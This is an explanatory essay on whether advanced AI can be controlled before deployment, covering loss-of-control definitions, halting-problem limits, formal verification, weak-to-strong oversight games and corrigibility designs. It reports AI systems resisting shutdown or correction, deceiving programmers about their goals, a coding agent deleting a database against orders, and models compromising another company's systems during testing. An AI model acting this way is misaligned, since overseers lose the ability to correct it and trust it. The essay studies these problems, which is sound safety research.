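# Whether advanced AI can be controlled before it is deployed, and how companies frame the question

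## What it means to control an AI system before deployment

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means people's practical ability to direct, correct and stop it, whatever its own aims are. Most machines pose no special difficulty, since an operator can cut the power to a lathe, for example. AI is harder to control because developers train a modern system on enormous numbers of examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do afterwards. Companies also let these systems act for increasingly long stretches without anyone checking each step. A developer that wants to use or sell a system therefore has to judge beforehand whether people will be able to control it, and decide what evidence would be enough to show that they can.

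The question arises mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and for the agents that developers build from them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and acting on other systems. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus review of the science, described agents that consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That description was soon out of date. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

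### Control and alignment

Control concerns what people can do about an AI system, such as shutting it down. It differs from alignment, which is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its developers intend. The two are easy to confuse because an aligned system gives people little reason to shut it down.

Suppose a company builds a system to keep a power grid running as cheaply as possible. The system does exactly that, but it acts faster than any operator can follow, and nobody built a way to override it. The system is aligned but cannot be corrected, so if the company later realises that it should also have asked for a reserve against cold winters, it cannot change the system's goal.

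The reverse case has happened in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers never lost control of it because they could end the run at any time.

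Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, argue that alignment with the developers' aims is sufficient for control, though not necessary. An AI system that runs the power grid may be a counterexample to sufficiency, depending on what its developers intended. If they intended it to accept correction, a perfectly aligned system will do so, a property researchers call corrigibility, but if they intended only cheap electricity, alignment doesn't ensure that they can stop it. Alignment may also become necessary as systems grow more capable. As Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, safety measures that contain a weak misaligned system may not contain a much more capable one, and researchers dispute whether any measures would.

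*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation by scoring a model on how far its aims diverge from what people intend, its ability to do harm and its ability to get past monitoring, then multiplying the three scores. A model with bad aims and a great ability to do harm therefore still scores low overall if it cannot get past monitoring.

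In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the literature for discussing loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control of things they care about even if every AI system can still be switched off, for example when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court. Engineers usually mean something narrower, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as managing a running system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome.

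The narrower sense is better for a decision about one system, because a company can check whether it is able to stop a model but can hardly check whether a whole society will keep getting what it wants. Still, Chin and colleagues are right that control comes in degrees and that it always matters who holds it. For example, when a model refuses a customer's request because its developer trained it to, the developer has control and the customer has a little less.

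### Four ways to obey a command

How much control people have over an AI system also depends on how it interprets their instructions. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who calls out "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
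- Under implicit control, the car applies some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under intention-based control, the car works from a model of the passenger, infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom, and drives on to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, the car does not wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

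Yampolskiy's own name for the rest-stop case is "aligned control"; Uuk and colleagues renamed it to avoid confusion with alignment in general.

Literal obedience is dangerous here, and it is not even fully possible, since no system can carry out the order "Disobey me." Each step away from it makes the car more sensible but also more dependent on guessing what the passenger wants. The car can guess wrong, as when it heads for the rest stop although the passenger has just smelled smoke and wants the shoulder. The car that drives to the gym may be entirely benevolent, but the passenger no longer controls anything. Yampolskiy uses this trade-off as part of his argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Uuk and colleagues draw a more practical line in the middle of the list. They define loss of control as the failure of implicit or intention-based control, so that developers can no longer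 reliably predict or steer the system.

### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the methods for controlling it into two classes. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises the division.

Capability control limits what the system can do. Developers can confine it physically or restrict the information that passes in and out. They can make it depend on rewards that people hand out, stunt it with inferior hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically when it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection tries to give the system aims that serve people. Developers can write ethical principles into it directly, teach it to stay within certain constraints, give it a procedure for working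 out better moral rules than its makers could state, or start with something already benign, such as a human brain, and extend its abilities.

Bostrom found weaknesses both in constraining an AI system and in choosing its goals. Complete isolation would lose most of the benefit of having the system, and a system that works for rewards might calculate that people will not deliver them. A superintelligence with the goal of maximising happiness might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts.

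The two classes also differ in timing. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary, and thinks developers probably must build in the right motivation at the design stage. If so, a company deciding whether to release a finished model can still tighten the limits around it, but can do little about the model's aims except examine them or send the model back for more training.

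### Degrees of losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control strictly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of guidelines under the AI Act, defines the risk more broadly, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

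Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on how the term is defined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The incident arguably counts under the Code, because the system's users could not reliably direct it, but not under the Report's definition, because regaining control was simple. The Playbook used the Report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that it left open whether an incident would count if recovery was possible but very expensive. Such an incident would count under the 2026 wording.

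One review of 130 works found only 12 scenarios of lost control concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. It proposes three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The review puts its upper limit at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

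The scale is meant to combine severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a huge disaster that ends quickly or a small one that nobody can end. They present the boundaries as rough, and the three terms are more useful as vocabulary than as measurements. The terms do bring out one practical difference, which is that after a deviation the developer can still find and fix the fault.

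People can also lose control of an AI system that doesn't resist them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In the passive case, people may still be able to shut the system down, but they can't tell when they should.

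Researchers have paid most attention to active loss of control. The 2026 edition of the Report concentrates on it, and so do Uuk and colleagues. There is a reasonable case for this focus, since a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. But passive loss of control comes from how widely and how trustingly people use a system, so a model could pass every test of its own behaviour and still contribute to it.

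### Before which deployment?

Developers make a general-purpose system in stages. Pre-training feeds a model vast amounts of data over weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training refines that model, partly by rewarding outputs that developers want and penalising those they do not. Developers then combine the model with tools, filters and an interface, and deploy the resulting system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* splits deployment into internal deployment, for the developer's own use, and external deployment, for customers or the public.

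"Before deployment" can mean before the public gets the system or before the company's own staff do, and there may be some time between the two. Writers on the subject disagree about which they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) equates the deployment decision with the decision to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, reports that "deploy" could in most cases be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use.

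Whether "deployment" includes internal use decides which models escape scrutiny. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because the systems a company runs privately today shape what it will sell later, and how soon. The same paper warns that regulation blurs the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a system in daily use inside a company may fall under no obligations. A check that takes place only before public release comes after this internal use.

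By late 2026, OpenAI had moved the starting point for control earlier still. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage: containment in isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have the model. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-and-penalty method of post-training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal evaluations. The incident supports starting earlier, because controls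 introduced only at the release decision would have come too late to prevent it.

### Judging in advance

Judging whether an AI system can be controlled is no easier before deployment, because a test that produced a severe loss of control would itself be the disaster. A car maker, by contrast, can crash a car, examine the wreck and change the design. Huang and colleagues write that loss of control is "fully observable only post hoc", and by then the chance to prevent it may have gone.

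Any judgement made before deployment about whether an AI system can be controlled rests on indirect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three things a system would need to undermine human control: the capabilities to do so, a propensity to use them that way (what a model tends to do, not what it is able to do), and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Developers can look for each of these in advance, but they cannot observe all three combined at full strength in the real world.

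Huang and colleagues compared their combined score for 13 models with how often those models failed in contained simulations, where failing meant completing a harmful objective without the monitor catching it. The two correlated at 0.84. This strong correlation suggests that tests needing few resources can predict the results of tests needing many. However, the researchers built each simulated scenario from the same factors that the score measures, so some agreement is less surprising, and a simulated failure is not a real loss of control.

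Models can now often detect the tests, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. When Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of properties relevant to loss of control, they found none whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They rated the risk "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. That evidence comes from systems dating from mid-2025 or earlier.

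Better experiments would help, but perhaps only up to a point. Uuk and colleagues suggest that, for the most dangerous properties, no responsible researcher may be able to run a test realistic enough to be conclusive. This leaves policymakers with what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, they may adopt useless or even harmful measures, and if they wait for better evidence, they may leave society exposed.

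## Whether control can be guaranteed in advance

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so some researchers want a mathematical proof that people will be able to control it. A proof covers every case within its assumptions. But computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues argue that whether a system will harm people is one of those questions.

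### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten finishes. Another program might try one combination of whole numbers after another, looking for an exception to Fermat's Last Theorem, and stop only if it finds one. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat made this claim around 1637, but nobody could be sure the search would run forever until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

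The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can do this correctly, in finite time, for every program and input.

The usual proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a halting checker, a program that correctly predicts whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then build the checker into a new program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When Contrary receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

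### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues grant that developers already have a perfectly reliable set of control strategies, written in a precise programming language. They then consider a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides for every program R and every input D whether running R on D would harm people. They prove in four steps that no such procedure can exist.

1. Take any program T and any input I. T only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
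2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no procedure can reliably contain it. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, and infer that no general test could establish whether a machine is superintelligent.

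The proof that Harm cannot exist is valid, but it barely depends on intelligence. It assumes only that R can run arbitrary programs, as any laptop can. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident "for all practical purposes" that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the theorem.

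The theorem also does not stop anyone from settling a particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. When the paper appeared in 2016, nobody could prove how about 40 tiny programs with five internal states would behave. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every program of that size with a computer-checked proof. A company deciding whether to use a model is also assessing one particular program, although a vastly larger one.

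### Ways round the theorem

The theorem covers only arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy accepts, but developers can choose what they build. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to control an unknown intelligent machine, "we would be toast". A programmer can instead write a program and its proof together, using only constructions whose behaviour is provable, though this narrows the choice of systems. Alfonseca and colleagues note that verification has worked for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. Frontier models are far from meeting this standard of proof, because their behaviour comes from training.

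Yampolskiy agrees that designing for safety could work in theory but thinks it unlikely in practice, and supports this with a calculation. A leading machine-learning conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, or 1%. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, leaving a 91% chance of an "arbitrary" one. But workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first general AI. The word "arbitrary" is also a mistake, because a careless developer's system is still one particular program. Checking it may be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't make it impossible.

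A developer could also limit how long a program runs. The halting problem then no longer applies, because a checker can run the program up to the limit and see what happens. But this takes as long as running the program, and the checker has to repeat it for every possible input. An input of only 300 binary digits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. A time limit on the program doesn't limit its effects either. A program that runs for one second can send an email that does damage for years, so the checker would have to predict events outside the computer as well as inside it. Tight limits would also rule out the long tasks that companies want agents to do.

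The most promising way around the theorem is a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe. This doesn't contradict the theorem because the checker will reject some harmless programs, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that every harmless run must go ahead. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way, and programmers accept it because they can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it passes. Nobody knows how to do that for a frontier model. A strict checker would currently reject all of them, so a company that required this guarantee would have no frontier model to deploy.

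### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy's thesis that nobody can fully control advanced AI draws on results from a dozen fields, including control theory and population ethics, and doesn't depend on the halting problem. Some of these results are proofs, though they generally prove something narrower than the thesis.

The shortest argument against guaranteed control is the paradox of the order "Disobey!" Whether a system obeys or disobeys this order, it has disobeyed. The logic is sound, but operators don't need a system that can follow such an order. A passenger who can stop a car, redirect it and have it repaired has practical control of it, even if the car can't carry out a contradictory command.

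Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence must be unpredictable, because a person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that nobody can predict every decision, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical predictions may still beat chance. A novice playing a chess grandmaster can't foresee the grandmaster's moves but can foresee losing, so the ability to predict outcomes is reassuring only if the AI system is not an opponent.

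A similar argument, from unexplainability, is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so can't fully represent a mind that has more. If that is right, people can't completely understand such a mind. But no engineer holds every detail of an airliner in mind either, and partial explanations can be enough to find a fault. It is still unknown whether they would be enough for a superintelligence, and comparing numbers of states can't settle it.

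Yampolskiy's argument from unverifiability is harder to dismiss. A person checking a proof can make a mistake, the checking software can have bugs, and a physical computer may not behave like its mathematical model. He cites the programmer Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." A proof therefore never gives complete certainty, but that is true of all mathematics, and people still rely on it.

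The rest of the case is inductive. Yampolskiy has collected dozens of AI failures and expects them to become more frequent and more serious. Yampolskiy also infers from the record of security systems that every one eventually fails, and sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. Yampolskiy's reply to the example of babies, who get far more capable adults to look after them, is that they are cared for but not in charge. These are serious reasons for pessimism, but they are generalisations from existing systems, and a new design could break the pattern.

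Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible. Two people his paper quotes would not accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who is not optimistic himself, objected that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it has no solution.

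Much of the disagreement is about how strong a guarantee of safety should be required. Yampolskiy holds that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". If he is right, anything short of a perfect guarantee is inadequate. His claim seems too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is better than one in ten. But a developer who rejects it still has to say how low the probability must be and how to verify that it is that low.

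### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Russell, set out a research programme that aims to produce such numbers. They accept that tests alone can't give a high degree of confidence. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They propose an alternative with three parts.

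- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification describes, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will meet the specification for every input, and a weaker one is an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges that Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

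The programme is a version of the strict checker, so the halting problem is no obstacle. The hard parts are the world model and the specification. A bridge engineer has to model loads and materials, but the world model for an AI agent has to include the people it deals with. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every relevant future effect and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. If the model leaves something out, the system can still be dangerous even when the proof is flawless. They also concede that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data.

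### What verification now reaches

Formal verification, which means proving that software has a stated property, used to take too much labour to be widely practical. As late as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as too expensive for most production use. AI has since removed much of that obstacle. In September, Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

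The following month, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, turned to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to 180 million lines.

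The method began with existing "fuzz tests", which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. Even millions of trials leave most inputs untried. Anthropic and Theorem restated what each test looks for as a mathematical property of the compiled program, and Claude then wrote a proof that the property holds for every input under 64 megabytes. The core of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points to the libraries, on a simplified model of one type of processor, RISC-V, that does one thing at a time. The libraries may still have other bugs. Even so, the project took a few weeks, and Claude found and patched bugs along the way.

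The range is still growing. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete run of a Linux program on x86, a processor type that is far more common but also harder to model.

All these proofs concern properties that people can state exactly. A crash happens inside the machine, so it can be defined using only things like memory addresses and exit codes, and the existing tests for the 123 libraries had already defined it. "Does no harm" is a statement about people and about cause and effect. A program that runs a power grid could work for years without a memory error and still leave a hospital without power. Similarly, engineers could prove that the software running an AI model never crashes, but the proof would not establish what the model might write or do, because the model's behaviour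 comes from billions of numbers set by training.

People also make mistakes when they specify much simpler things. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified code. In 80 of its 161 entries, they found arguably wrong specifications that the benchmark's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude from their work at a verification company that specifying and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. If so, easier proofs bring us closer to proving "does no harm" only to the extent that AI can also help people say what they mean by it.

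Verified software can also fail because of flaws in the tools it depends on, as Yampolskiy would expect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean software it relied on. Verification is still useful, since fixing a shared tool benefits everything built on it. Lean's developers fixed the first bug completely within five days.

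The most immediate use of formal verification for control is probably to check the barriers around an AI model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists containment among the properties that formal verification can establish, provided that the mathematical model matches the real system. A company might prove that a barrier has no flaw of a certain kind even if it knows very little about the AI model behind it.

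### Weaker systems supervising stronger ones

When nobody can write a specification for a system, a person or another system has to judge its behaviour as it happens. People will struggle to do this for a system more capable than they are. One proposal, scalable oversight, is to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this works as the gap in ability grows.

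They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker, and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the attacker's rating is H and the overseer's is G, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the attacker has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues compared skill in each game with general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

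| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change in a program | 10.0% | Attacker |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% | Overseer |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

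These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point lead over an attacker of equal general ability, and game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Against an attacker 400 points more capable, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. Adding an intermediate system halfway between them creates two contests, each with a 200-point lead and a 76% chance of success. Both must succeed, so the overall chance is 58%. A second intermediate system lowers it to 56%, because there is one more contest that can be lost. If the attacker has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues find that a single step appears best.

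The percentages should be given little weight. The models date from early 2025 or before, the attackers were only playing a role, and the experiments tested single contests, so the figures for chains are calculations that treat each link as independent. The approach is more valuable than the numbers because it gives a way to discuss partial safety. Engels and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators limit the risk of core damage to below 1 in 10,000 per year, and want a comparable figure for loss of control. They also calculate that if each year brought an independent 1% chance of losing control permanently, the chance of having lost it would reach 50% after about 69 years.

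The proofs of 2026 are evidence on the other side. The core of Rocq is far less capable than Claude, yet it checked 180 million lines of Claude's work, and nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. Proof checking gives the overseer an enormous advantage, and Engels and colleagues recommend looking for contests of this kind. Oversight by a less capable system can still be effective when a task has an exact test of success, but most of what companies want from agents has no such test.

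More capable AI could also change how much oversight is necessary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and argues that automating the research could widen or narrow the gap. Better tools might help people understand and check the work, but automation might also give them more to check. Even a company with the tools and staff may decide that using them costs too much.

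## Building systems that accept correction and shutdown

A company that cannot prove a system harmless, and cannot watch everything it does, needs to be able to correct mistakes once it finds them. That is easier if the system accepts correction and shutdown. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to design such systems, which they call corrigible. No design yet meets all the conditions for corrigibility and also fits the way companies train frontier models.

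### Why a system might resist shutdown

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows Stuart Russell's summary of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If someone switches the robot off on its way to the café, no coffee will arrive, so a plan that keeps people away from the switch is more likely to succeed.

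The same reasoning applies to changing a system's goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. If the programmers made a mistake in the formula and try to replace it, the agent will judge the replacement by the old formula, under which it scores poorly. Even if the agent knows that the programmers meant something else, it has a reason to stop them or to deceive them about what it is maximising.

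This argument is about ideal maximisers, and trained models may not behave like them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out Paul Christiano's opposing view that corrigibility may be a stable result if training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown. On this view, a roughly corrigible system will help people correct its remaining flaws. The paper finds that no result so far settles the matter.

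### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues set four conditions for a corrigible system.

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, people's attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct and stop it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

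They consider these conditions so important that a failure to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project.

If an agent gains by misleading its programmers, adding penalties for deception and for blocking its shutdown button would lead it to look for ways to mislead them that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want a system with no incentive to resist, which is safer than one that has the incentive but can't act on it.

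The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" reduces the problem to a single shutdown button so that it can be studied mathematically. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any helpers or successors it builds should also obey the button. While the button is unpressed, the agent should do its normal task. None of the designs the paper examines meets all five requirements.

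### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent system would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to whether the detonation happens.

An agent is indifferent to shutdown only if it expects the same reward from shutting down as from continuing. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its task, and the programmers also award it a fixed number of points for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button. If the award is 2, the agent gains by preventing the press. If it is 15, the agent gains by causing the press, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it. An award of exactly 10 removes both incentives,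 but if the agent then wins the lottery and expects 1,000 points from continuing, it again gains by preventing the press.

The solution Soares and colleagues examine is to keep recalculating the award. Let U_N be the score for the normal task and U_S a score for shutting down properly. If the agent takes action a and someone then presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

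and E means the expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second takes away what it expects from the shutdown itself. The total is the same either way, so the agent won't pay even a tiny cost to make a press more or less likely. When the press comes, f(a) is already settled and the agent can only improve its score by shutting down properly.

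The compensation also removes the agent's incentive to make shutdown work properly. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could do a little extra work to make the machinery obey the shutdown button. If it doesn't, U_S will be very low when someone presses the button, but f(a) makes up the whole loss, so the agent skips the work, however little is needed.

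The formula also rewards an agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if the button isn't pressed is 10, and the formula gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that had no access to the button might cause damage to get people to press it.

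Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear in such cases. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely would require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

Later versions fixed some of this. *Human Control* (2023) credits a method called causal indifference with giving agents a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that ignore it, but concludes that no algorithm yet makes a system accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one agent meets all five requirements, but only within stated boundary conditions. It also warns that one correction may make a system that learns from feedback less likely to accept the next.

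### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead leave the system unsure what people want. In their game, a robot is considering an action and tries to do whatever is best for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and letting the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

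- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot will leave its off switch alone if the human is rational and the robot is unsure whether its planned action would be good or bad. The robot does this because the human's decision whether to switch it off provides useful information about that action.

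If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot gains 10 with probability 0.6(1 − e) and loses 10 with probability 0.4e, so deferring yields 6 − 10e on average. Deferring is better than acting without asking only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, because it gets 10 by acting and the same by asking, or less if the human might wrongly stop it.

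If the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, deferring beats acting only when the human's chance of being wrong, e, is less than the robot's, 1 − p. A system that is right 99% of the time would defer only to people who err less than 1% of the time. So the game gives a system less reason to accept correction as its judgement improves, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to control a superintelligence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and point out that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. A superintelligence might reasonably regard every adult the same way.

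Soares and colleagues had already also objected that the uncertainty has to be about the right thing. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would want to find out. But it would be certain that satisfaction was the goal, so it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

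### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruption without planning to. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in reinforcement learning. For example, a warehouse robot might earn 1 point for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. Fetching then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes from outside.

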